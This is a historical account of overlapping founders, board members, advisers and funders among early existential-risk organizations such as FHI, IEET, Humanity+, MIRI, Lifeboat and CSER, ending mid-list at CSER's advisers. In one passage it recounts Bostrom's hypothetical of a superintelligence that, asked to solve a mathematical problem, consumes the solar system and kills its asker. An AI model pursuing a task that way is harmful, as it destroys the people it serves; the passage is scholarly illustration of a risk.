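# Shared founders, advisers and donors among early existential-risk organizations

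## The organizations and the kinds of tie between them

Existential-risk organizations study dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and how to reduce them. Hardly any existed before 1998. By 2013 there was one at Oxford, one at Cambridge, a research charity in California that worked on artificial intelligence (AI), and several smaller think tanks. A small group of people founded, advised, staffed and funded most of them. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, helped found three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded another with two backers, and in 2008 he spoke at a conference run by Bostrom's Oxford institute. The overlap may have influenced research and reputations, or it may only show that the field was tiny and its members had all met. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what each kind of tie allowed a person to do.

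### Three terms

An existential risk is usually defined as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. In their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) treat that paper as the start of existential risk as a unified subject.

The second half of the definition extends it beyond extinction. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four outcomes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and only a bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, people go on living but never develop into "posthumanity", meaning successors with far greater abilities than ours. A reader who does not care about becoming posthuman may not see that as a disaster. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging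 Technologies (IEET), pointed out that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge used a plainer test on its website, a threat to the existence of the whole species. Two organizations could therefore share people and a vocabulary but mean different things by "existential risk".

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not it would end humanity. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, put both kinds of risk under a single research programme on its first web page. The programme's first question was about threats to the survival of the species, and its second was about other risks with worldwide effects.

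Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits of body and mind. It belongs in a history of extinction research because, as Beard and Torres argue, the technologies that transhumanists hoped for were also the ones that could do the most damage. People who had spent the 1990s thinking about molecular machines and superhuman AI were early to worry about them. The astronomer Martin Rees, later a founder of CSER, came to the same worry by an older route, through scientists alarmed by nuclear weapons and pollution.

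### The organizations

The table gives each organization's purpose at or near its founding. A dash marks a size for which there is no firm figure.

| Organization | Founded | Place | Founders | Legal form | Size by 2013 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | California | Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson | US charity | No employees; spent $209,000 in 2013 | Prepare the world for nanotechnology and make it safe |
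| World Transhumanist Association (later Humanity+) | 1998 | Britain and online | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Membership association | – | Make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline |
| Singularity Institute (MIRI from January 2013) | 2000 | Atlanta area; San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | US charity | Spent $702,000 in 2013 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI |
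| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | New York | Chris Phoenix, Mike Treder | Non-profit project | – | Study the effects of molecular manufacturing |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Early 2000s | Nevada | Eric Klien | US charity | – | Help humanity survive existential risks |
| IEET | 2004 | Connecticut | Nick Bostrom, James Hughes | Non-profit think tank | – | Promote the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities |
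| FHI | 2005 | Oxford | Nick Bostrom | Institute within a university | Director and three paid researchers in its first years | Study humanity's long-term prospects |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | United States | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Non-profit think tank | – | Study and reduce global catastrophic risks |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Centre within a university | Newly launched | Study and reduce risks of human extinction |

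The organizations had little money. The Foresight Institute's *Form 990* for 2013, the annual return that US charities file with the tax authority, lists no employees and three voting board members. The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that January, spent more than three times as much as Foresight, but even that would have paid for only a handful of researchers. With so few posts, some people will hold several without anyone having planned it. A count of shared names therefore overstates the case for coordination unless it allows for how few people were available.

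A single year's figure can also be misleading. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the charity's filings by the American news organization ProPublica, spending fell from $1.31 million in 2012 to $702,000 in 2013. Income from services fell from $295,000 to about $1,200 over the same period, after the charity sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

The organizations' purposes also changed. The Singularity Institute set out to build an AI, but it stopped using that wording on its tax returns in 2007. The stated aim in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025) is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". Someone who lent their name in 2001 was supporting a different project from the one an adviser joined in 2011.

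In a scholarly history, Beard and Torres write that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute alone in 2005, and they get its original name slightly wrong. The date needs correcting because others will copy it. The charity's own tax return lists 2000 as its year of formation, and the web chronology *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July 2000 and three founders. The clearest evidence against the 2005 date is a notice by Yudkowsky in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, which the chronology's dates place in April 2001. The error may come from the institute's move to California in February 2005.

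### One scene in the 1990s

Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes clubs in the 1970s and 1980s for life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival), space colonies and futurism, which had little to do with one another. Max More and Tom Morrow began *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thought its email list mattered more. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s.

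He remembers Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and the economist Robin Hanson as two of the list's more thoughtful regulars. Both later held positions at FHI. Bostrom used the list to recruit. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (Bostrom, 1997), he named four existing groups (in Sweden, the Netherlands and Boston, plus the Extropy Institute's worldwide network) and mentioned that he would meet David Pearce that Sunday to plan a British one. Three months later, in *Announcement* (Bostrom, 1998), he told list members that the World Transhumanist Association existed, that membership would be free, and that it needed people to run web pages and design a logo.

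The new association was partly a reaction to the extropians. Bostrom explained in the 1997 message that they combined transhumanism with a political belief in something like anarcho-capitalism, an economy without a state. He and Pearce wanted the association to be open to all political views and respectable to universities.

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute also grew out of the Extropian and Foresight communities. On 1 January 2000 he posted a plan for reaching superhuman AI to three mailing lists, including the Extropians', and in May he rushed out a technical document in time for a Foresight gathering. The institute was founded that July.

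The early discussions took place on an email list rather than in a university department mainly because of money and prestige. Sandberg (2024) observes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the closing report on FHI, that academic funders prefer work with a known record and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with neither. An email list cost almost nothing and required no degree. People who would later found rival or allied groups also took part in the same arguments there, years before there was any institution to join.

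This account is biased because Bostrom was writing the history of a movement he had helped organize, and he names the regulars he remembered. Nobody has counted the list members who founded nothing. The scene also explains Cambridge less well than it explains Oxford or California, since Price and Rees were established academics with careers outside it.

### Founding, governing, advising, paying and working

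A founder picks the name, the purpose and usually the first colleagues. Bostrom and Pearce did this for the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom also wrote its founding statement of views, a long list of questions and answers, with comments from more than fifty people. Founders have a lot of influence at the start but later lose it unless they take another post.

Serving on a governing board is a longer-lasting tie. Board members are legally responsible for the organization, can hire and dismiss its head, and approve its budget. In 2014 Edwin Evans chaired MIRI's board without pay. Yudkowsky served as a director and secretary and received $103,120, so he helped oversee an organization that paid him. Board size also matters, because on a board of three, such as Foresight's in 2013, any two members can outvote the third.

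An adviser has no legal power. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a Wikipedia article that a blogger reposted, lists Foresight's co-founder, Christine Peterson, among the Singularity Institute's advisers. She had probably agreed to be listed, but the list doesn't show whether anyone asked for her advice or took it. The organization may get much of the benefit from such an arrangement, because it gains a respectable name for its website.

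Donors have influence because the recipient may want more money from them. That influence is weakest with unrestricted funding, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, and strongest with a grant for a named project. FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that staff produced the required "deliverables" while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about, and that they did some less relevant research "just to pay the bills". The European Union had no seat at the institute and was not part of the network, but its money determined much of what the staff wrote.

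An institute can dismiss its employees, but they do its work, so whom it hires determines what it can publish. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical researchers on AI safety, which had only recently become a core part of its academic research. Some titles fall between adviser and employee. Hanson was a "research associate" of FHI while he was a professor elsewhere, and we can't tell from the title alone how much he did for FHI.

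One person often has several of these ties, and influence is most plausible in such cases. From here on, a "shared member" is someone with an official role at two or more of the organizations at the same time. Having a shared member is evidence of contact between organizations, but evidence of control would also have to include a vote, a budget, or a decision traceable to that person. Yudkowsky's 2001 notice about his own institute's tax status appeared on Foresight's website, which listed him as a "Senior Associate". This shows that the two organizations were on good terms, but it gives no reason to think that either had a say in running the other.

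### The record and its gaps

Most of the evidence comes from archived staff and board pages, US tax filings, the institutes' own reports, donor lists, and memoirs written years later.

Archived web pages are a good source for titles but a poor one for dates, because a page may have gone up long before the Internet Archive first captured it. The first capture of the Singularity Institute's site dates from 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding. Compilers of web chronologies rely on such captures and on domain registrations, as the entries in *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* show. They also make mistakes, such as the MIRI chronology's summary putting the change of name in 2012 when it happened in January 2013. *Timeline of AI safety* has CSER launching in 2013, a year after its founding, though 2013 may be when the centre opened.

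Tax filings are more reliable but have large gaps. According to ProPublica, a charity with less than $50,000 a year in revenue need only file an electronic postcard, which ProPublica leaves out of its database. The smallest groups can therefore operate for years and leave almost no financial record. FHI and CSER were parts of British universities and filed no US returns of their own. Even for the Singularity Institute, ProPublica's extracted figures begin in 2010 and its lists of directors in 2014, so identifying earlier board members requires checking the old forms individually or using archived pages. The public copy of a return normally omits donors' names, so the donor lists that charities chose to publish are important evidence.

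The Oxford Martin School's accounts differ on when its funding of FHI ended. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012 as the end of the School's direct funding, while a 2018 news item, *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, has the funding running until 2015. The later date may include money for joint projects, but the two accounts do not make this clear.

Memoirs describe motives and meetings that no form records, but hindsight can distort them. Sandberg warns that his report on FHI is partly oral history and is neither unbiased nor complete. The *Asterisk* magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats a story that Bostrom won over the donor James Martin after sitting next to him at an Oxford dinner. The article calls the story lore and says the details are hazy after twenty years.

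The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation are the least documented organizations. Their rows in the table are based on general accounts, not founding documents or tax returns, and so are the founders given for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Any map of the network will tend to put Bostrom's Oxford institute and Yudkowsky's charity at its centre, partly because they were central and partly because they left far more records to check.

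## Nick Bostrom as founder, director and adviser

Nick Bostrom was a 24-year-old doctoral student at the London School of Economics when he announced the World Transhumanist Association in February 1998. By 2005 he had helped start two more organizations, one of which he ran for nineteen years. No other founder in the table above started more than one of the listed organizations. If any one person linked the early organizations, it was most likely Bostrom.

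| Organization | Bostrom's role | Dates | Started with |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association | Co-founder | From 1998; no leaving date | David Pearce |
| *Journal of Transhumanism* | Co-founder, first editor-in-chief | Editor until 1998 | David Pearce |
| IEET | Co-founder | From 2004; no leaving date | James Hughes |
| FHI | Founding director | 2005–2024 | – |
| Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, Oxford | Director | 2011–2014 | – |
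| Singularity Institute, CSER, Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Adviser, in common accounts | No firm dates | – |

### Dates and offices

Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* dates the association's founding to 1997, but the mission statement in his announcement gives 1998. He was meeting Pearce about a British group in late 1997, so the earlier date probably refers to those talks.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom recalled that he and Pearce wanted to rid transhumanism of the "cultishness" that critics saw in its earlier gatherings. The association started with two documents, a short Declaration and a much longer list of questions and answers. Sandberg, Pearce and Max More all contributed parts or ideas to the list. The Declaration, in the text that Bostrom reprinted in 2005, says it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through fear and needless bans, and also tragic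 "if intelligent life went extinct because of some disaster or war".

The association grew to about 4,400 members, with chapters in many countries, according to an undated biography on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and other thinkers. In 2004 Bostrom obtained $10,000 for it from a private donor, and it published a revised edition of his questions and answers. James Hughes, an American sociologist, became its executive director that year and stayed until 2006, according to *James Hughes*, a short biography from the American television series Closer To Truth. Hughes presumably took over the day-to-day running. It is unclear when Bostrom left. His CV gives no date, and the last work it lists for the association is from 2004.

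Bostrom and Hughes also founded IEET in 2004. The Edge biography describes it as "a kind of virtual think tank". In his CV, Bostrom does not list IEET among his positions, and its name appears only in the title of a 2009 book to which he lists a contribution. Urbanomic's author note, *Nick Bostrom*, introduces him as co-founder of both transhumanist organizations. Such notes don't show when he stopped taking part, since he would still be a co-founder after leaving.

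FHI followed in June 2005. From 2011 to 2014 Bostrom also directed the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology at the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift to the university had created. Bostrom records a £1.2 million grant for the programme, without naming its source, and another £225,000 from a private donor. The School's direct grants to FHI were £309,000 for 2009 to 2011 and a £108,000 extension for 2012. This may explain most of the disagreement over when the School stopped funding FHI, since the direct grants ended at the end of 2012 but Bostrom's second Oxford Martin programme ran until 2014.

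Accounts of the field commonly describe Bostrom as an adviser to the Singularity Institute, CSER and FLI as well. His CV lists none of these roles, but this proves little, because it also omits his undisputed part in founding IEET. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, an undated page about FLI in an online database, lists Bostrom without a role but labels Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church "Advisor". Any role he had at FLI must date from 2014 or later, because the institute was founded that year.

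An archived staff page with a capture date would settle each case. Without one, the adviser titles are fair evidence that Bostrom was on good terms with the three organizations, but they do not show that the organizations shared him as a member in any particular year.

### What a founder brings along

When Bostrom started a second organization, the most tangible thing he could reuse from the first was a journal. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, he and Pearce started it in early 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and their association published it until November 2004. IEET, a think tank then in its first year, took over the peer-reviewed journal, which had more than six years of back issues, and renamed it the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Hughes have all been editor-in-chief, so the journal has links to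 the association, to IEET and to FHI, where Hanson was later a research associate.

Some of Bostrom's colleagues also joined him at FHI. Sandberg, who had helped with the association's questions and answers, came to Oxford for an interview in July 2005 and started work in January 2006. The journalist Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Sandberg lodged with Bostrom in the philosopher Derek Parfit's house, where Bostrom collected the rent. Eric Drexler, the co-founder of the Foresight Institute and another member of the Extropian circle, also joined.

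Bostrom probably hired these two partly because he already knew them, but there are other, more ordinary explanations. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and Bostrom wanted people who could work across several subjects without an established method. In 2005 few people fit that description and also wanted a short contract to study the distant future, and many of those who did were already on the same mailing lists. The other early researchers, among them Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel, do not appear in Bostrom's account of the 1990s scene.

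Bostrom's wider contacts are harder to trace, but a few can be dated. The philosopher Julian Savulescu told him that James Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford, which led Bostrom to make his case to the university's fundraisers. In 2005 he and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short paper in *Nature* on the odds of a doomsday catastrophe, nine years before Tegmark helped to found FLI. Bostrom also lists Martin Rees as a referee, with the title President of the Royal Society. Rees held that office from 2005 to 2010, so the two men knew each other well enough for a reference before Rees co-founded CSER.

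Academics in every field write papers together and vouch for one another. But two of the people involved here later founded institutes devoted to the same subject, and both already knew Bostrom's work by then.

### The paper and its journal

The definition of existential risk was the most influential idea Bostrom took from one organization to the next. He had a first version of the paper *Existential Risks* in 2001, when he was a lecturer at Yale. It came out in March 2002 in volume 9 of the journal he and Pearce had founded, which their association published.

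Bostrom had given up the editorship in 1998, so he presumably did not accept his own paper. The journal's history lists its editors without dates, so it is unclear who did. The name on the issue is also uncertain. If the journal was renamed in November 2004, as stated in its history, the paper appeared in the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom always cites it under the journal's later name, but he also uses that name for his 1998 editorship, so his citations don't show which name the issue carried.

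The association probably helped the paper by providing somewhere to publish it. The journal's editors say they have accepted about a fifth of submissions and welcome subjects that other journals "shun as too speculative, radical, or interdisciplinary". Bostrom could get into stricter journals: *Mind* printed a paper of his in 1999 and the *Journal of Philosophy* another in 2002. But those papers were about probability and what we can infer from our own existence, which philosophers already argued over, whereas a general survey of the ways humanity might end didn't belong to an established debate.

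The paper's definition refers to the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of its potential, without mentioning humans, so if flourishing posthuman successors replaced people, that would not be an existential catastrophe. Beard and Torres trace the definition to two of Bostrom's commitments, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being summed over everybody who ever lives, including people who do not yet exist. On that view, the loss of the future is far worse than the deaths of those now alive.

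Bostrom drew a practical rule he called Maxipok from the definition, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who uses this rule to choose what to study or fund would rank even a small chance of irreversible collapse far above a war or an epidemic from which humanity recovers. A donor who accepts the definition but rejects the total view of well-being need not accept that ranking.

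The definition then travelled by several routes:

- In 2003 Bostrom wrote an invited entry on human extinction for the *Encyclopedia of Population*.
- FHI opened in 2005 with global catastrophic risks as one of its three lines of work, and the domain existential-risk.org dates from July 2006, according to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.
- Alexei Turchin, a Russian writer on global catastrophes, translated the paper in 2007.
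- The political scientist Arjen Boin reprinted it in 2008 in *Crisis Management*, a collection from the academic publisher SAGE.
- Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* the same year, with Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković as editors.
- Bostrom returned to the subject in 2013 in the journal *Global Policy*, with "Existential Risk Reduction as Global Priority".

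Beard and Torres consider Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk perhaps the most canonical to date. They attribute its importance to its scope. Earlier writers had mostly considered one threat at a time, while Bostrom treated all of them as examples of a single problem. The philosopher John Leslie had surveyed the full range of threats before him, and Rees published his own survey in 2003, putting civilization's chance of surviving the century at about half.

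FHI surely helped spread the definition, because from 2005 it gave Bostrom a staff and an Oxford address. The list shows that the definition also reached people who owed him nothing, such as the editor of a textbook on crisis management. Not everyone who knew him adopted it. CSER's website used the simpler test of a threat to the whole species, although Rees was one of the centre's founders. The wording seems to have spread at least as much because people found it useful as because they knew Bostrom.

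### What he controlled

Bostrom had real power at FHI, where he chose the first researchers and shaped what they worked on. His staff did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. He told Ough that he thought of them as jewels and wanted to build a setting that would let them work with as few distractions as possible. He also kept a score for the institute on a whiteboard and never explained how he calculated it. Staff believed he changed the number at night.

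FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and faculty staff interviewed Sandberg before he got his post. The first grant paid for a few people for three years, and researchers worked on temporary contracts, so Bostrom had to keep raising money for people he had already hired. The institute closed in April 2024. Its farewell statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Bostrom, who had been director for nineteen years, could not keep it open and went on to found another organization, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

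Bostrom had less control over the World Transhumanist Association. He wrote most of its longer founding document, which gave him considerable influence in a movement held together by ideas. But he and Pearce had set up the association to include transhumanists of all political views, and such a broad group is hard to direct. Within six years, Hughes was running it.

There is no sign that Bostrom controlled anything at IEET, where Hughes held the executive post. Bostrom may well have had a board seat at the beginning, since founders usually do, but his CV lists no IEET office, grant or project.

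Bostrom's influence at the Singularity Institute did not depend on his title. As an adviser, he could not hire Yudkowsky or overrule him, but he could help people there publish academic work. He and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, and in 2013 he published "Why We Need Friendly AI" with Luke Muehlhauser, who was then head of MIRI. Ough treats the work with Yudkowsky, who had no university post, as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

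Ideas also moved in the other direction, and earlier. The 2002 paper describes a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. Beard and Torres describe Bostrom as echoing Yudkowsky in this passage. On AI, then, Bostrom took some of his lead from Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist whose institute he reportedly advised, although their official titles would suggest the reverse.

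Bostrom's CV records a grant of £284,000 from FLI to FHI for 2015 to 2019, but doesn't say when he advised FLI. If he was already an adviser when FLI made the grant, he had ties to both the donor and the recipient. That would be a closer connection than an adviser's title usually implies, though it would not have given him a vote on the grant.

### Why IEET went another way

Sharing a founder is not enough to give two organizations the same purpose. Bostrom co-founded IEET, which also owned the journal that had published his definition of existential risk, but IEET did not become an existential-risk institute.

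Hughes had other priorities. In 2004, the year of IEET's founding, he published *Citizen Cyborg*, in which he argued for what he called democratic transhumanism. Governments would regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, and individuals would keep control of their own bodies. In a conversation with Vilaça, Karasinski and Rueda (2024), *Technological progress, unemployment and universal basic income*, he called himself a lifelong left-wing social democrat and said he had edited a journal called *EcoSocialist Review* for seven years. Most of the conversation is about jobs, pensions, health care and whether the state should pay everyone a basic income.

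Hughes accepts that catastrophe is possible, since he thinks technology has opened up a huge range of futures, "from apocalypse to millennium". He wants to make society as equal and liberal as possible now, so that whatever comes is more likely to be equal and liberal too. He therefore disagrees with Bostrom's Maxipok rule, as well as having different interests. Maxipok puts avoiding irreversible disaster first and leaves the quality of the surviving society for later, provided that society can still improve. Hughes starts with the quality of society because he doubts anyone can foresee which disaster or utopia is coming.

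The journal changed along with its owner. In 2014, twelve years after publishing *Existential Risks*, it devoted an issue to technological unemployment and basic income, which included an article by Hughes.

Neither founder seems to have explained the divergence directly. Hughes does not discuss IEET's choice of subjects in the 2024 interview. Bostrom's 2005 history, published in the journal that IEET had just taken over, has one sentence on the institute and does not mention that he helped to found it. He does name Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself, but not Hughes, as transhumanists for whom reducing existential risk was a central preoccupation.

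The most likely explanation is that IEET took its direction from the person who ran it. Within a year, Bostrom had his own institute, FHI, which could offer salaries, and he had little reason to fight over the direction of a smaller one. The two institutes would also have looked fairly similar at first. Ough writes that FHI in its early years was mainly concerned with the ethics of human enhancement, which was also IEET's subject. Their work diverged as FHI wound down its enhancement work in the early 2010s and turned to AI.

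IEET never dropped the subject of existential risk altogether. Hughes, its executive director, spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks, according to the speakers' biographies in *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*. According to the Wikipedia mirror Knowledge (XXG), IEET led or co-sponsored five conferences in 2014, including one in April on the future of love, sex, marriage and beauty and one in June called Global Existential Risks and Radical Futures, both in Piedmont, California.

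## Shared board members and advisers

By 2008 Bostrom and Hughes each ran their own institute, but both still sat on the governing board of the World Transhumanist Association, which was calling itself Humanity+ by January 2009. On 8 January 2010 IEET (2010) announced that four of its people were stepping down from that board: Bostrom, Hughes, the blogger George Dvorsky and Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Two other IEET people, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Mike LaTorra, were staying on, and Goertzel was to chair the board. According to the notice, the four men had served since the board began in 2001, which fills a gap in Bostrom's CV.

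Until then, at least six people from IEET helped to govern Humanity+. Directors "set policy goals and oversee their implementation", according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2008 World Transhumanist Association Board Elections* (2008), a notice from an affiliated group whose voting members could all vote in the election. Directors served two years, and five seats were up for election in January 2008. The same group's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists five more winners a year later, plus three people with terms for 2009 only. If those three replaced directors who had left early, the board had ten members and most of them were from IEET.

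No other two organizations in this history are known to have had boards so closely linked. These two were transhumanist organizations that did not focus mainly on extinction.

### Twelve people and five organizations

One way to compare such overlaps is to use a table with people in rows, organizations in columns, and a 1 wherever someone has a listed role. The overlap between two organizations is the number of people with a 1 in both columns, divided by the number of people on the shorter of their two lists. It is 0 if the organizations share nobody and 1 if everyone on the shorter list is also on the longer one. The shorter list is the right divisor because a board of five can share at most five people with any other organization.

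The table below lists roles held at some point in 2008 or 2009. "Head" means the person who ran the organization day to day, whatever their title.

| Person | Singularity Institute | Humanity+ | IEET | FHI | Lifeboat Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | 0 | 1 (board) | 1 (chair) | 1 (head) | 0 |
| James Hughes | 0 | 1 (board) | 1 (head) | 0 | 0 |
| Giulio Prisco | 0 | 1 (board) | 1 (board) | 0 | 1 (adviser) |
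| Mike Treder | 0 | 1 (board) | 1 (title unclear) | 0 | 0 |
| Ben Goertzel | 1 (staff) | 1 (board) | 1 (title unclear) | 0 | 1 (adviser) |
| Aubrey de Grey | 0 | 0 | 1 (fellow) | 0 | 1 (adviser) |
| Ray Kurzweil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (adviser) |
| Peter Thiel | 1 (adviser) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Vassar | 1 (head) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (adviser) |
| Michael Anissimov | 1 (staff) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anders Sandberg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (staff) | 0 |
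| Sonia Arrison | 0 | 1 (board) | 0 | 0 | 1 (adviser) |
| **Listed** | **4** | **6** | **6** | **2** | **6** |

Some of these entries are better documented than others. IEET's newsletter *EMERGENCE* of 31 July 2008 lists Bostrom as chair, Prisco as a board member and the gerontologist de Grey as a fellow. Bostrom's CV omits his role as chair, so it understates his formal authority at IEET.

Prisco, a former manager at the European Space Agency, succeeded Hughes as the association's executive director in November 2006, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006). The Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile *Giulio Prisco* lists him on the boards of both the association and IEET, and on a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The profile still uses the association's old name, so it probably dates from 2007 or 2008.

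Most of the Singularity Institute's column comes from *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, became an adviser in February 2006. Goertzel became director of research in September 2007, and Vassar became president and Anissimov became media director in early 2009. *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, the Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile of him as an adviser, also lists him as the Singularity Institute's director of research, so he held both roles at once.

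A 0 means only that there is no firm evidence of a role in those two years. By April 2011, Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was a director of the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom, de Grey, Thiel and Christine Peterson were advisers, according to the reposted article *Singularity Institute*. Some may have joined well before then. LittleSis lists Sandberg as a Humanity+ board member but gives no date.

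These are the ten pairs:

| Pair | Shared people | Shorter list | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity+ and IEET | 5 (Bostrom, Hughes, Prisco, Treder, Goertzel) | 6 | 0.83 |
| Humanity+ and Lifeboat | 3 (Prisco, Goertzel, Arrison) | 6 | 0.50 |
| IEET and Lifeboat | 3 (Prisco, Goertzel, de Grey) | 6 | 0.50 |
| Singularity Institute and Lifeboat | 2 (Goertzel, Vassar) | 4 | 0.50 |
| Humanity+ and FHI | 1 (Bostrom) | 2 | 0.50 |
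| IEET and FHI | 1 (Bostrom) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Singularity Institute and Humanity+ | 1 (Goertzel) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Singularity Institute and IEET | 1 (Goertzel) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Singularity Institute and FHI | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| FHI and Lifeboat | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The twelve names are a selection weighted towards people with several roles, so the figures illustrate the method and do not measure whole boards. A full count would include directors who appear at only one organization, which would probably lower most of the ratios.

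The small numbers also make the results fragile. Without Goertzel, the Singularity Institute would lose its only ties to Humanity+ and IEET. If Bostrom, de Grey and Kurzweil had already held their 2011 roles at the institute in 2009, its overlap with FHI would rise from 0 to 0.50 because of one man's advisory title, and its overlap with IEET would double to 0.50.

The kind of role matters more than the ratio. The last table contains seventeen overlaps, counting a person once for each pair of organizations they connect. Only Bostrom and Prisco certainly sat on two governing boards, in both cases those of Humanity+ and IEET. The other fifteen overlaps each involve at least one position as an adviser, fellow or employee, or one with an unclear title.

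The method also misses people who had influence without a title. Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there too. In late 2008 the two held a long public debate about how fast AI might improve itself, which the Singularity Institute later published as a book. Hanson would still get a 0 in the institute's column because he had no title there.

### Lifeboat's hundreds of advisers

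The Lifeboat Foundation has an overlap of 0.50 with three of the other four organizations. This is better explained by its inviting nearly everyone than by its being the hub of the network. KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation assembles 200 experts to deal with future existential risks* (2006) reports that its scientific advisory board had 200 members in 23 sub-boards on 1 September 2006. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008) had announced its 500th member by 10 January 2008, a gain of about eighteen people a month, and it later reached 1,600. The members included Nobel laureates in physics, economics and literature.

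A list as long as Lifeboat's can share many names with another list by chance. Suppose 1,000 people in the world would agree to advise an organization of this kind, and Lifeboat has signed up 500 of them. A list of ten people drawn at random from the same thousand would share five names with Lifeboat's on average, an overlap of 0.50, even if the two organizations had never been in touch. Two lists of ten drawn at random from that pool would share only 0.1 names on average, so even one name in common would be worth investigating.

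The pool of 1,000 is hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to a pool of any size. An overlap is meaningful only if it is larger than chance would produce. This is hard to show for Lifeboat because it is so large, but easy to show for two small boards that share five members.

Lifeboat also advertised its connection to advisers who had roles at other organizations. In an announcement about the new Singularity University, a teaching venture on a NASA site in California, the Lifeboat Foundation listed nine of the university's faculty and advisers as "Lifeboat Foundation's", including Kurzweil, de Grey and Goertzel. Kurzweil had helped found the university, and there is no reason to think that any of the nine got their roles there through Lifeboat.

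The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) lists ten candidates for Humanity+'s board in January 2010. At least four of them, Vassar, David Orban, Natasha Vita-More and Kristi Scott, were also on a Lifeboat board. The four had little in common beyond having accepted Lifeboat's invitation, so their candidacies did not amount to a Lifeboat bloc.

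Lifeboat claimed in its *Press Releases* that its board members had done more than lend their names, by writing reports, giving money, organizing events and joining its staff. This was true of some of them. Vassar's profile in Lifeboat's *Advisory Board* credits him with writing its NanoShield proposal, on defences against dangerous nanotechnology, with the researcher Robert Freitas. A table of ones and zeros counts an unpaid adviser who did this work the same as a Nobel laureate who only agreed to be listed.

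Databases can inflate the overlap further if readers count every entry as an organizational role. LittleSis, which users edit, lists the psychologist Steven Pinker under "Leadership & Staff" on a page about this circle, although it labels him a "Speaker". It also lists Sandberg as a "member" of the Singularity Summit, which was an annual conference.

### Cambridge's new names

The best evidence from the end of the period is CSER's own list of founders and advisers, which survives in two versions. The first, printed in KurzweilAI's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) on 29 June 2012, had three founders and eight advisers. The advisers included Bostrom and Max Tegmark, the physicist who had written with him in 2005. The second, dated December 2012 and preserved in *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2013), had the same founders and 23 advisers, 13 from Cambridge and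 10 from outside.

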